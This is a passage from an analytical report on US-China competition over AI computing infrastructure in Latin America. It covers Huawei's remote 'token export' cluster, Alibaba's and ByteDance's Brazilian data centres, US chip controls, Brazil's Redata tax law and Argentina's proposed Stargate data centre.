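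One cluster would be useful to a country such as Peru, but Chinese companies are buying on a far larger scale. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, enough for about 156 clusters, according to Bloomberg figures cited in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, expects new American limits on renting Nvidia chips to Chinese companies to hurt Chinese AI in the short term and speed up the development of domestic alternatives. The limits will probably also increase Chinese demand for domestic chips, so Latin American buyers may have to wait.

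### Exporting tokens from Shantou

In mid-November, a computing cluster for foreign customers began operating in Shantou, a port city in southern China. It uses Ascend 950DT chips and cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. Huawei developed it with several other Chinese companies, including Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry, which runs it. The cluster is next to a station where undersea cables belonging to state-owned China Telecom come ashore.

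In the "token export" business model, a company in Lima sends its text by cable to Shantou, where chips process it and generate an answer that is sent back to Peru. China sells computing power while keeping its chips in the country, but Peruvian customers have to send their data to China.

With remote processing, Huawei needs no land or electricity in Peru, and Peru's customs service has no chips to inspect. Huawei can also use the same machines for Chinese customers when foreign demand is low. São Paulo's working day, from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., runs from 8 p.m. to 5 a.m. in Shantou, when Chinese offices are mostly closed.

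Remote access also makes American controls harder to enforce. It is unclear whether sending a question to an Ascend chip counts as using the chip under the US guidance, and a customer may not know which chip produced the answer. A local Ascend data centre would be much easier for American officials to find.

Text requires so little data that cable capacity is not an obstacle. At about four bytes a token, a billion tokens come to 4 gigabytes, which a single 200-gigabit-per-second channel can carry in less than a fifth of a second. Delay is a bigger problem for some customers. A round trip from Chile takes at least 200 to 270 milliseconds, so a program that makes 30 calls in a row would spend six to eight seconds waiting for signals to travel.

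| Service for a customer in São Paulo | Where the text is readable | Foreign government with the clearest claim to it | Must accelerators enter Brazil? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei model on servers in São Paulo | Brazil | China, through the operator | Yes |
| Model on the Shantou cluster | China | China, through the operator and the location | No |
| American model on an American cloud in São Paulo | Brazil | United States, through the operator | Yes |

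Token export therefore gives customers less protection than a Chinese cloud region in their own country. A Brazilian court can order an inspection of Huawei's servers in São Paulo or seize them, but it has no such power over servers in Shantou. Brazilian law also restricts transfers of personal data abroad, so a hospital would need a legal basis to send patients' notes to Shantou. The risk is much lower for a company that wants product descriptions translated.

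According to Cueva, Huawei promises regional customers that its GLM service will process their data in temporary memory and then discard it. This would reduce the damage if someone later broke into Huawei's storage, but it would not stop anyone with access to the running machine from copying the data first. Customers also have few ways to check whether Huawei keeps the promise.

### Alibaba's region in Brazil

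Alibaba Cloud's two Brazilian data centres form its first cloud region in South America. They are meant to speed up AI work, according to TransMedia's *Alibaba sigue los pasos de Huawei e invierte en dos datacenters* (2026). Alibaba also plans to offer Brazilian companies tools for building, managing and protecting AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Alibaba and Huawei have clouds of similar size worldwide. Alibaba has 31 regions with 106 availability zones, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba Cloud запустила свой первый облачный регион в Бразилии* (2026), and Huawei has 34 regions with 103 zones. Alibaba is well behind in Latin America, where it has regions only in Mexico and Brazil. It plans to spend $53 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide, but most of that could go outside Latin America.

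Alibaba is relying on local firms to find and serve customers. Insi, a Brazilian technology company, will build services for businesses on Alibaba's cloud. 4Linux, which specialises in open-source software, will help companies use Alibaba's Qwen models and train their staff. These partnerships give Brazilian firms a share of the revenue and a reason to recommend Alibaba.

A second Chinese provider gives Brazilian buyers more price competition and makes them less dependent on Huawei. But moving from Huawei to Alibaba would do little to reduce a government's legal exposure to China, because both companies are subject to Chinese law.

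### The warning of August 2026

Juan Pablo Segura, head of the State Department's Western Hemisphere bureau, issued the American warning three days after his appointment, Cruz reported. Segura named Huawei, the network equipment maker ZTE, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the radio maker Hytera and the drone maker DJI. He wrote that Chinese law requires them to cooperate with the intelligence services, creating risks of espionage, cyberattacks and network interruptions. He urged American partners to switch quickly to trusted suppliers "to protect their citizens and their sovereignty", according to Dominican Republic Post's *Embajada de China señala como intimidación tecnológica y difamación acusaciones* (2026).

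Chinese diplomats replied within days. Chen Luning, China's ambassador to the Dominican Republic, called the allegations "pure invention" and accused the United States of a Cold War mentality. The embassy also defended Chinese companies on price and quality, according to El Día's *Alerta de Estados Unidos alcanza a empresas tecnológicas chinas en RD* (2026). On August 24, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused American officials of "blatant tech-bullying and unilateral coercion", according to Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. allegations aimed at Chinese tech firms* (2026).

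Segura described no incident, and the Chinese officials offered no independent tests of their companies' equipment. Both sides mainly argued about who should be allowed to influence the choice. Lin's point about competitive prices is probably more persuasive to a finance ministry. The ambassador's appeal to states' right to choose their partners would be more convincing if China did not itself pressure governments over their dealings with Taiwan.

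Alibaba's absence from Segura's list is odd. The legal argument applies to Alibaba as much as to Huawei, and a cloud company that runs AI models handles far more readable text than a drone maker. The list probably reflects older American concerns about telecom and surveillance equipment. If the US government wants to keep Chinese companies away from the region's data, it will eventually have to address cloud services directly.

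### American measures against Chinese equipment

On July 22, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises electronic devices for the US market, voted to refuse new devices that contain certain parts from listed Chinese companies. *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that until then another company's product could be approved even if it contained a Huawei chip. The first two bans, in October, were on a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, according to The Rio Times' *US Bans 2 Devices With Huawei Chips* (2026).

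Reuters reported on August 4 that the Trump administration was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese data-centre devices. TransMedia's *Data Centers de Huawei en Chile, México, Brasil,Perú y Argentina* (2026) relayed the report and suggested that the ban could harm Huawei's sites in those five countries.

An American import ban on Chinese devices seems unlikely to have much direct effect in Latin America, because Huawei can ship a server from China to Chile without passing through an American port. The indirect effects could be larger. A manufacturer that wants to sell one model everywhere may stop using Huawei's parts, and American cloud companies may apply the same purchasing rules in Mexico and Brazil. Huawei's own data centres would be little affected unless Washington also put pressure on their customers.

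### Evidence for the security claims

Segura is right that Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services. Other American officials and publications go much further. *China's Digital Invasion in Latin America*, published in Diálogo, the US military's magazine for the region, claims that Chinese companies must hand over the data they collect and that, according to many experts, data from Latin American street cameras ends up in Beijing. But the law obliges companies to help when asked, not to transfer all their data routinely, and it does not show that anyone has sent the footage.

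The closest precedent is from Africa, where the French newspaper Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for and built the headquarters. China and the African Union denied the report, and Huawei, which had supplied equipment for the building, denied any part in a leak. If Le Monde was right, China was willing to use such access, but this does not prove that Huawei knew.

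There is also evidence that governments misuse the Chinese technology they buy. Jili points to concerns about the political misuse of Huawei surveillance tools in Uganda and Zambia, where the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped officials spy on opponents. Huawei denied it. People in Latin American countries with weak courts may have more to fear from the local police than from Beijing, and replacing Huawei's cameras with American ones would not remove that danger. Jili also notes that Western and Israeli companies sell intrusive tools, such as the Pegasus spyware, which makes the American warnings look selective.

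In Latin America, the United States Institute of Peace found evidence of bribery and below-cost selling by Huawei but none of data leaks or sabotage. The risk from a leak would depend on the customer. China is the largest buyer of Chilean copper, so knowing Codelco's costs and production plans could help a Chinese buyer negotiate, while a supermarket's stock records would be much less useful.

The risk that Huawei will cut off service is the most speculative. There is no well-known case of it doing so to a Latin American customer on Beijing's orders, and this would damage its sales everywhere. Huawei's supply problems have come mainly from American controls, which cut its access to advanced chips, so customers have some reason to worry that it will be unable to expand its service.

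For most companies, the public evidence supports precautions rather than a ban. They can encrypt sensitive files with their own keys, use Chinese models only for text that would do little harm if leaked, and keep a second provider. Governments have a stronger case for excluding Chinese clouds from defence, policing and identity records, because a single leak could do lasting harm. The same caution would apply to an American provider if the records concerned relations with the United States.

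### Strategic displacement

In *The Battle for Latin America's AI Future* (Americas Quarterly, 2026), Brian Fonseca and Alexandra Bishop argue that the United States should curb China's technological presence through "strategic displacement". This means competing with Chinese suppliers in selected sectors and providing credible alternatives rather than relying on bans.

A ban imposes costs on the buyer, as Costa Rica's did when it excluded Huawei from 5G. An attractive alternative would let the buyer switch when its contract ends or its equipment wears out. This approach suits the cloud well because most companies already use several providers and can move one program at a time.

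Limiting the policy to certain sectors also makes it affordable. The Atlantic Council reports that Chinese offers are 30 to 40% cheaper. At that discount, the $8 million that the United States planned to spend on replacing Huawei equipment in Panama would close the price gap on $20 million to $27 million worth of American contracts. Those contracts could provide secure cloud services to several health ministries or electricity regulators, though they would not change the whole market. The price gap may be smaller for cloud services alone, in which case the money would cover more contracts.

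The United States struggles to offer credible alternatives to Chinese providers. Its government can lend money or insure an investment, but it cannot order Amazon to build in Lima. Francisco Urdinez, a political scientist interviewed in China Focus' *How China Displaced the United States in Latin America*, traces China's rise to two decades of American retreat from trade, investment and development finance. A few subsidised cloud contracts would not reverse that retreat. Urdinez also warns that a response based on security may make up for lost economic influence in the short term while further damaging American credibility.

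In *Francisco Bencosme Testimony*, Bencosme (2026) told a US congressional commission that the United States should engage the region on its own terms and not try to constrain its choices. Offering better products fits this advice more easily than making China's removal the goal. A Peruvian official may welcome a cheap American cloud and still resent a requirement that Peru give up Huawei. The visas revoked in Chile would make it harder to present such a condition as voluntary.

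The economist Marc Levinson expects closer relations with Latin America to bring the United States and China only minor economic gains, and he considers the strategic fears on both sides overblown. He may be right about the region as a whole, but a selective policy can be worth its cost if a leak would be serious enough in just a few systems, such as a national identity database.

Supporters of digital non-alignment object more fundamentally to displacing Huawei. Eduardo Levy Yeyati warned in Americas Quarterly in 2025 that the region faced a "digital dependency trap" between the United States and China. If Huawei were driven out completely, Latin American customers would lose a competitor that helps keep American prices down and would depend even more on companies under American law. They benefit most if the United States makes a better offer and Huawei stays in the market.

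Peru would be a good place to try the policy. A full American cloud region in Lima would give banks a local alternative to Huawei without requiring anyone to switch. If the banks stayed with Huawei at similar prices, service or habit would explain its success better than the lack of a rival.

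## Brazil: the ByteDance data centre and a policy of buying from both sides

The Brazilian company Omnia is building a 300-megawatt data centre in Ceará, on Brazil's north-eastern coast, for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. It would be ByteDance's largest data centre outside China. Work on the site was continuing in early December 2026, but the new American chip rule had held up a $1.2 billion loan for the project. Brazil relies largely on American cloud services, welcomes Chinese investment, and is spending public money on its own computing.

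### The site at Pecém

The data centre is in the port complex of Pecém, about 60 kilometres from Fortaleza, where several undersea cables land. Omnia, which belongs to the Brazilian investment firm Pátria, will own and run the building and lease it to ByteDance. Casa dos Ventos, a wind-power company, developed the project with Omnia.

The ByteDance data centre's 300 megawatts would equal about a fifth of Latin America's installed capacity of 1,450 megawatts. At full load it would use 2.6 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 0.5% of Brazil's electricity. Its site is outside the Southeast, the region with 110 of Brazil's 160 or more data centres, according to Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026).

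ByteDance said earlier in 2026 that the data centre would support TikTok only in markets outside the United States, Europe, China and Brazil, and that it was not building the site to train AI models (Ximenes, 2026, *Financiamento bilionário de data center do TikTok no CE atrasa*, citing Bloomberg). The site is in an export processing zone, where companies get tax relief for selling abroad, which may be why ByteDance left Brazil out.

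The project is therefore quite different from Huawei's cloud regions. A bank in Lima that rents Huawei servers depends on a Chinese company for its own records. At Pecém, a Chinese company will use Brazilian land and electricity to serve people in other countries. Brazil gets construction work, rent and some export income, but its hospitals and banks get no new cloud supplier.

### R$200 billion and a stalled loan

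The usual figure for the project is more than R$200 billion, which Cedar News' *Data center da ByteDance no Ceará movimenta mais de R$ 200 bilhões* (2026) repeated in late November. That amount, $33 billion to $40 billion at five to six reais to the dollar, looks too high for 300 megawatts. In 2025 Nvidia estimated that an AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, chips included. At that rate, this one would cost $15 billion to $18 billion even if ByteDance filled it with Nvidia's best products.

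The larger figure probably includes later stages and years of replacing old servers. ByteDance was considering a second phase at Pecém and looking for developers, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026), published a week before Washington announced the chip rule. Diário do Nordeste's *Além do TikTok* (2026) also mentions a possible separate R$350 billion data centre nearby, citing one anonymous source.

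Neither company appears to have published how much it has spent so far. The $1.2 billion loan is the best guide to what outside investors were ready to commit, and it is only 3 or 4% of the headline total. A data-centre building with its power and cooling typically costs around $10 million a megawatt, so the loan might cover 40% of that cost for this site, and none of the servers.

BNP Paribas, Bank of China, Citigroup, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and Santander were among the banks that began offering shares of the loan to other lenders around September, hoping to finish in November. Then Washington announced that Brazilian companies would need licences for advanced chips, and some banks that had already approved their part suspended it and began new reviews of the regulatory risk, Ximenes reports. InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos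 EUA; entenda* (2026) adds that construction is continuing.

There is no public report that the Commerce Department has refused a licence for Pecém. The rule caused the delay simply by making lenders less certain that the tenant could equip its building. The restrictions have also affected $480 million of ByteDance-linked financing in Asia, according to *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* (Machado da Costa, 2026).

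### The chips ByteDance may use

An advanced Nvidia chip at Pecém could need an American licence for any of three reasons: the buyer has its headquarters in China, as ByteDance does; the importer is Brazilian, as Omnia is; or the data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. That many H100s would use only 0.4% of the site's power, so ByteDance would exceed the limit almost immediately.

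TikTok's feed is an obvious example of the commercial recommendation systems that the rule exempts. But the Bureau of Industry and Security attaches this exception to its limit on serving Chinese companies. The licence requirement for Brazil has a different exception, for companies with American headquarters. Omnia could therefore still need a licence even if TikTok's feed qualifies for the first exception. This is probably the simplest reason why, as Machado da Costa writes, the exception does not guarantee chips for Ceará.

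Until November, Omnia could have bought Nvidia chips and rented them to ByteDance. It could not now avoid the limit on serving Chinese companies by ordering chips for another customer and reassigning them to ByteDance later. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also covers changes of use after delivery.

ByteDance can still open the site without advanced accelerators. Ordinary processors and disks, which these controls do not cover, can store videos, send them to phones and handle comments. Recommending videos is harder to do cheaply without accelerators, though chips below the controlled level could do some of it.

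ByteDance could also use Chinese accelerators, since it already buys Huawei's Ascend chips in China. Using them in Brazil would raise questions under American guidance that treats certain Ascend chips as products of an export violation. Omnia's lenders include an American bank, so it would have a strong reason to object. Experts told Bloomberg they expect the restrictions to make Chinese data-centre investment in Brazil "more complicated, but not impossible", and Nvidia can still apply for licences.

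### Land and water

The Anacé, an Indigenous people who live around Pecém, object that the authorities approved the project without consulting them, and they fear for their land and water. Brazil has ratified the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, which requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples about measures that may affect them directly. That duty does not depend on whether the building stands on Indigenous land, so it could still apply even though the data centre is in an industrial zone.

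On September 14, 2026, federal prosecutors and public defenders filed a civil suit against the data centre (Diário do Nordeste, *MPF e DPU protocolam na Justiça ação contra data center do TikTok*, 2026). Two days later, four civil-society groups, including the consumer institute Idec and the Instituto Terramar, called for work to stop immediately (Fischer, *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok*, 2026). Omnia did not expect the suit to delay construction (Diário do Nordeste, *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará*, 2026), and so far it has not.

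A developer can often solve a water problem by changing the design. In Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, Google first wanted to extract at least 169 litres of groundwater a second. After residents objected, it withdrew the plan and proposed a design that used no water for cooling, according to LatinAmerican Post's *Latin America's Data Center Gold Rush Tests Water, Power, Sovereignty* (2026). The demand for consultation at Pecém is harder to satisfy because it concerns a decision the authorities have already made, and each month of construction makes that decision more expensive to reverse.

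The project also faces domestic risks unrelated to US policy, such as this suit. A court order to stop building would worry the banks at least as much as the chip rule does.

### American money in Brazil

American companies have sold cloud computing from sites in Brazil for much longer. Amazon opened its São Paulo region in 2011, followed by Microsoft in 2014 and Google in 2017. Microsoft is investing another $2.7 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure, the LatinAmerican Post reports. Amazon announced in 2024 that it would spend R$10.1 billion (about $1.8 billion at the time) by 2034.

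| Commitment | Amount | Period | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance at Pecém, headline total | $33–40 billion | Several years | TikTok users outside Brazil |
| Loan to Omnia for Pecém | $1.2 billion, on hold | First stage | TikTok users outside Brazil |
| Microsoft | $2.7 billion | Three years from 2024 | Mostly cloud customers in Brazil |
| Amazon | $1.8 billion | To 2034 | Mostly cloud customers in Brazil |
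| Brazil's national AI plan | $4 billion | Four years | Brazilian firms, researchers and public services |

The American investments matter far more to a Brazilian company that wants to rent computing power, even though the headline total for ByteDance's project is seven to nine times that of the two American ones together. The Pecém loan is less than half of Microsoft's commitment, and the American figures leave out more than a decade of earlier building.

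*China inaugura nova fase de investimentos no Brasil com data center* (Levorato, 2026) presents Pecém as the start of a new phase of Chinese investment in Brazil, in which Chinese companies move further into digital infrastructure. That description fits Alibaba's new cloud region better, because Alibaba wants Brazilian customers.

### Redata

Brazil tries to attract data centres mainly through a tax regime called Redata. It suspends four federal charges on data-centre equipment for five years: import duty, the tax on industrial products, and the PIS/Cofins levies on domestic sales and on imports. Brasscom, a technology industry association, says that taxes had made digital infrastructure up to 30% more expensive in Brazil than the international average. Its members benefit from the regime, so it had reason to choose a high figure.

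The government created Redata in 2025 through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but expires unless Congress approves it. Congress never voted on it, so it lapsed. José Guimarães, then the government's leader in the lower house, put its contents into a new bill. The Senate passed the bill on September 1, 2026 (Queiroz, 2026, *Senado aprova Redata sem mudanças de mérito e projeto vai à sanção*), and it became law on September 16. Guimarães and Cid Gomes, the senator who steered the bill through the upper house, both represent Ceará, which had an interest in the law because it hopes for more projects like Pecém.

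The government expects to forgo R$5.2 billion in tax in 2026 and about R$1 billion in each of the next two years, or $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion over the three years. The drop after 2026 probably reflects a wider tax reform that replaces PIS/Cofins in 2027. The law came out with only three and a half months of 2026 left, so the cost for that year may be well below the estimate.

Companies must give something in return and face penalties if they do not, according to *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada* (Senado Federal, 2026). *Redata vai à sanção com mudanças que abrem disputas sobre importações* (Queiroz, 2026) describes last-minute changes to two of the conditions.

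- **Imported equipment.** The lower house had suspended import duty only for products with no Brazilian "similar". The Senate changed this to products with no "equivalent national production". Officials still have to decide what counts as equivalent. If a slower Brazilian-assembled server counts, data-centre operators will pay duty on many of the machines they want.
- **Electricity.** A data centre must cover all its demand from renewable or "low-emission" sources. The lower house had written "clean" instead of "low-emission". Gomes rejected an amendment that named natural gas, but Senator Eduardo Braga mentioned hydrocarbons while defending the new wording, so a generous regulation could still let gas in.

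The Senate treated both as drafting changes, so the bill did not need a second vote in the lower house. Senate president Davi Alcolumbre warned during the debate that deputies might consider one of the changes substantive.

Redata makes it cheaper to put servers in Brazil, whoever owns them. Brasscom's best argument for it is the country's deficit in computing and information services, which reached $7.9 billion in 2025 and $4.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Some of that money pays for computing that could be done in Brazil. But as Queiroz points out, Brazil would have to import servers and accelerators to import fewer services. Spending would shift from imported services to imported goods, and the chips would still be American.

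The deficit is also a poor measure of dependence. If ByteDance runs TikTok for other countries from Pecém, Brazil may record more service exports and a smaller deficit, even though no Brazilian company would have gained computing capacity.

Luã Cruz and Tatiana Dias, who urged Lula to veto the bill, note in *O Redata avançou e a sociedade ficou de fora* (2026) that both he and his rival Flávio Bolsonaro had promised to attract data centres. They argue that data centres do not necessarily lead to local technological development. They are right, since a data centre needs few permanent staff and nearly everything inside it can be imported. Still, local servers shorten delays for Brazilian users and give Brazilian courts authority over the machines.

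### The AI plan, the supercomputer and the government cloud

The national AI plan, which Lula's government launched in 2024, sets aside R$23 billion (about $4 billion) over four years. Roughly R$13.8 billion is for innovation in companies and R$5.8 billion for infrastructure and development. Much of the money comes from a national science fund and the state development bank, BNDES. The plan comes to about $1 billion a year, an eighth of the computing-services deficit, so it can support selected projects but cannot replace what Brazil buys abroad.

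The most visible project is the expansion of public supercomputing. The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing already runs Santos Dumont, a French-built machine with American accelerators. If an accelerator costs $40,000 to $60,000, including its share of the server, the R$1 billion the government plans to spend would buy about 3,000 to 5,000 of them. They would draw perhaps 12 megawatts at most, or 4% of the power planned for Pecém.

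That would be a big improvement for Brazilian researchers. They could train medium-sized models in Portuguese without renting from an American cloud, and no foreign company could suspend their accounts. The laboratory would still need an American licence to buy the best chips and, a few years later, to replace them.

Two federal technology companies, Serpro and Dataprev, run a government cloud in their own data centres with technology from foreign providers. Because public employees control the buildings and machines, ministries have some protection from the American CLOUD Act, as long as the supplier has no remote access and Brazil keeps the encryption keys. The supplier can still refuse to renew a licence or provide updates, which would not stop the service immediately but would make it less secure and harder to repair. Serpro also resells commercial cloud services from American companies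 and Huawei, so a ministry can buy from both sides through one state company.

| Instrument | What becomes less dependent | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance data centre | Nothing for Brazilian users | Cloud, accelerators and models |
| Redata | The location of servers | Ownership of the cloud, accelerators and models |
| National AI plan | Some models and applications | Most commercial cloud services and all advanced accelerators |
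| Public supercomputer | Researchers' access to computing | Supply of accelerators |
| Government cloud | Custody of public data | Cloud software, updates and accelerators |

None of the five reduces Brazil's dependence on American accelerators, and it is hard to see how one could. Designing a competitive chip and finding a factory to make it would cost far more than the entire AI plan and take many years.

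### Tariffs and the trade investigation

The United States has also put pressure on Brazil through trade. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. He justified it largely by the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, Flávio's father, and by Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. The same month, the US trade representative opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows Washington to retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. The investigation covered digital trade and electronic payments, including the central bank's Pix system, as well as ethanol, intellectual property, corruption and deforestation.

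The tariff took effect in August 2025 with hundreds of exemptions, including aircraft and orange juice. Trump also exempted coffee, beef and some other foods in November. The disputes over platforms and payments concerned technology, but Washington was not publicly asking Brazil to exclude Huawei or refuse Chinese data centres in return for lower tariffs.

There is little sign that the tariffs changed any choice of supplier. ByteDance confirmed its investment in December 2025, four months after the tariff began, and Alibaba opened its Brazilian region the following August. Lula approved tax relief that helps American cloud companies, but Brasscom had been discussing the idea with the authorities since 2023. Brazil also kept its plans to regulate American platforms. In the week the chip rule came out in November 2026, the lower house was preparing to vote on a bill on large technology companies,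 according to The Brazilian Report.

On the public record, the chip rule appears to have done more to slow a Chinese project in two weeks than tariffs had in over a year. A tariff mainly hurts Brazilian exporters and their American customers, who have no say over what ByteDance builds, while a chip licence affects something the data centre may need. The public record might not show the tariffs' full effect, because officials could have quietly avoided a Chinese supplier to keep the trade talks going.

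### The case for buying from both

The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati argued for digital non-alignment in an essay that AS/COA published in August 2025. He compared it to the Cold War's Non-Aligned Movement, whose members took help from both blocs without submitting to either. A country that adopts a complete American or Chinese system gives its supplier power over prices, rules and future upgrades. Mixing suppliers lets a country bargain with each of them while it builds its own skills.

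He cites Brazil's AI plan as an example because it combines domestic models and computing with public finance and an active role in making rules at the G20 and the UN. He also recommends that countries act together. Shared technical standards would make it easier to change suppliers, and joint purchasing rules would make it harder for a great power to push one government into an exclusive deal.

Levy Yeyati wants Brazil to anchor this cooperation and suggests organising it through the Pacific Alliance "or similar regional bodies". Brazil is not a member of the Pacific Alliance, and its own bloc, Mercosur, includes Argentina, whose government has sided with Washington. Regional purchasing is a good idea, but there is currently no obvious organisation to carry it out.

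Cai Cuihong and Hou Lexuan, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, call much the same behaviour "multi-dimensional hedging", which they define as keeping up ties with several powers to avoid relying on one. Their study of AI strategy in Latin America, *拉美人工智能的多元对冲战略研究* (2026), compares the strategies of eight countries and finds that all put practical applications ahead of basic research, want state regulation, spread their partnerships widely and have little money to invest.

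Their hedging has three parts. In technology, a country buys from several sources, takes more care where its sovereignty is at stake, and uses the competition between suppliers to get better terms. In institutions, it combines foreign rules with its own, as Brazil has done with European ideas in its AI bill. In alliances, it works with neighbours and other developing countries on particular issues. The authors think the three parts strengthen one another because, for example, rules for changing suppliers make it safer to use a foreign one.

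Cai and Hou's most useful claim is that this strategy works only as long as the great powers keep competing and Latin American governments keep their own position ambiguous. They are less convincing on where the pressure comes from. They say China, the United States and Europe all try to build technological systems around themselves, but their examples of pressure on Latin America are American and European. Their study cites Levy Yeyati's essay, so it is not entirely independent support for his argument.

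### Two suppliers or two dependencies

The main objection is that adding a second foreign supplier makes a country with little computing of its own dependent on two suppliers rather than independent. Whether this is right depends on whether the suppliers can replace each other.

Suppose a customer buys from two sides, and each supplier independently has a 5% chance of cutting it off in a given year. If either supplier can do the whole job, the customer loses service only when both cut it off, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That is a twentieth of the risk of relying on one supplier. If the customer needs both, it loses service when either one cuts it off, and the probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%, almost twice the risk of relying on one supplier.

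Much of Brazil's cloud market is like the first case. A retailer that can run its website on either Amazon or Alibaba is safer using both, and gets a better price. It loses these benefits if it uses tools that work with only one of them. Using both also does not help keep records secret, because storing the same records with both companies gives two foreign governments a possible claim to them.

Pecém is like the second case because, if ByteDance wants advanced Nvidia chips there, the project needs both a Chinese tenant and American permission, and the lack of either can stop it. The 5% figures are invented, and the real risks are not independent, since the tenant's nationality is one reason permission is hard to get. But the loan shows how quickly trouble with one side can hold up a project that depends on both.

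Hedging may have made Brazil's position worse. If The Brazilian Report is right that the Pecém data centre put the country on Washington's list, every Brazilian company that wants advanced chips now needs a licence partly because of a facility that will not serve Brazilians. But Washington has cited only a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and Brazil might have ended up on the list anyway.

Levy Yeyati's advice is still better than either alternative. If Brazil had refused ByteDance, it would have lost the investment and remained just as dependent on Nvidia. An entirely Chinese system would have meant waiting for Ascend chips, which Huawei can barely supply to customers in China. Brazil's experience supports his point about building domestic capacity more than the idea that rivalry gives buyers leverage. Brazil attracted money from both sides, but it does not seem to have obtained a share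 of the computing at Pecém or any transfer of chip technology.

Brazil could ask for more in the second phase that ByteDance wants to build, since Ceará has the cables, wind and land. In exchange for its support, the government could require the company to reserve part of the new site for Brazilian universities. A few megawatts of ordinary processors would be useful to them and would need no American licence.

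## Argentina: political alignment with Washington and the Stargate project

While Brazil buys from both powers, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has openly sided with the United States. His government's biggest AI announcement came in October 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Sur Energy, a little-known local company, proposed a data centre in Patagonia costing up to $25 billion. A year later, construction had not started. Argentina has also signed a trade agreement with Washington that covers digital trade, but its Congress had not approved it by early December 2026. Huawei is still expanding in the country.

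### The letter of intent

OpenAI and Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a project they call Stargate Argentina. OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025) says the letter is "to explore a large-scale data center project". Sur Energy would lead the project, arrange the energy and find a cloud company to partner with. OpenAI welcomed the "potential opportunity to become an offtaker", meaning a customer that agrees in advance to buy what a project produces. The $25 billion figure came from Milei's office, as OpenAI's statement gave no dollar amount.

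OpenAI did not plan to invest in the project, according to Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025). Emiliano Kargieman, a co-founder of Sur Energy, said that investment funds would pay for the data centre and that OpenAI had committed to buying the computing power (Buenos Aires Times, *Chau GPT?*, 2026). OpenAI's own wording was much weaker. In August 2026, Kargieman said that "the ball is in OpenAI's court right now to sign the definitive contract", Miller reported for Reuters, so OpenAI had not firmly committed to buying it.

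The plan was for 500 megawatts, all from renewable energy. Construction would start in 2026, and the first 100 megawatts would be running by the end of 2027, according to La Nación (2025). At full load the site would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year. Wind farms in Patagonia produce roughly half their maximum output on average, so the data centre would need about 1,000 megawatts of turbines, plus another source for calm days. Kargieman said Sur Energy had supply contracts with the Argentine power companies Central Puerto and Genneia, although the Genneia deal was only a memorandum of understanding.

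Milei's office placed the project under RIGI, an incentive scheme that Argentina created in 2024 for investments of at least $200 million. RIGI offers lower corporate tax, duty-free imports of equipment, easier access to foreign currency and 30 years of protection against changes in the rules. It provides no money. Kargieman said the investment would be impossible without RIGI.

By May 2026, the developers had not applied to the scheme. A researcher at the environmental group FARN, which tracks it, counted 17 approved projects and 23 under evaluation, and neither group included Stargate. Sur Energy had been considering the provinces of Neuquén, Río Negro and Chubut, and by August it was working with Neuquén to find a site. In October, AgendAR's *La IA y la Argentina* (2026) found no known investment decision, no construction and no named cloud partner. In *Clima de negocios*, an interview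 with Kargieman for the news site Infobae, Catalano (2026) called the project "somewhat delayed".

### Why so much is announced and so little built

Stargate is one of several large data centres that companies have proposed in Argentina, and Miller describes four others. The country's existing data centres are all small, and most are in Buenos Aires.

| Project | Power | Stated cost | Position in September 2026 |
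|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Argentina | Up to 500 MW | Up to $25 billion | No site or final contract |
| Pampa Energía, Neuquén | Up to 500 MW | Almost $900 million for electrical infrastructure alone | Quoting energy prices to investors |
| Green Capital, Chubut | 300 MW at first | $3 billion | Looking for investors |
| FlexDomes, Neuquén | 120 MW at first | $1.4 billion | Looking for investors |
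| Free trade zone, Bahía Blanca | 30 MW at first | Not given | Building an IT park, with investment agreements pending |

The five projects total 1,450 megawatts, nearly five times the planned power of ByteDance's data centre in Brazil. Some of them may be competing for the same tenants, so the total probably overstates even what the developers expect to build. Pampa's potential investors want to start with a pilot of 20 to 40 megawatts, less than a tenth of the figure in the table.

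The costs are also hard to compare. Green Capital and FlexDomes expect to spend $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, while Stargate's headline figure works out to $50 million, probably because it includes the servers and chips. If so, the buildings and power systems would cost about $5 billion to $6 billion, and most of the remaining $19 billion to $20 billion would be spent on imported equipment.

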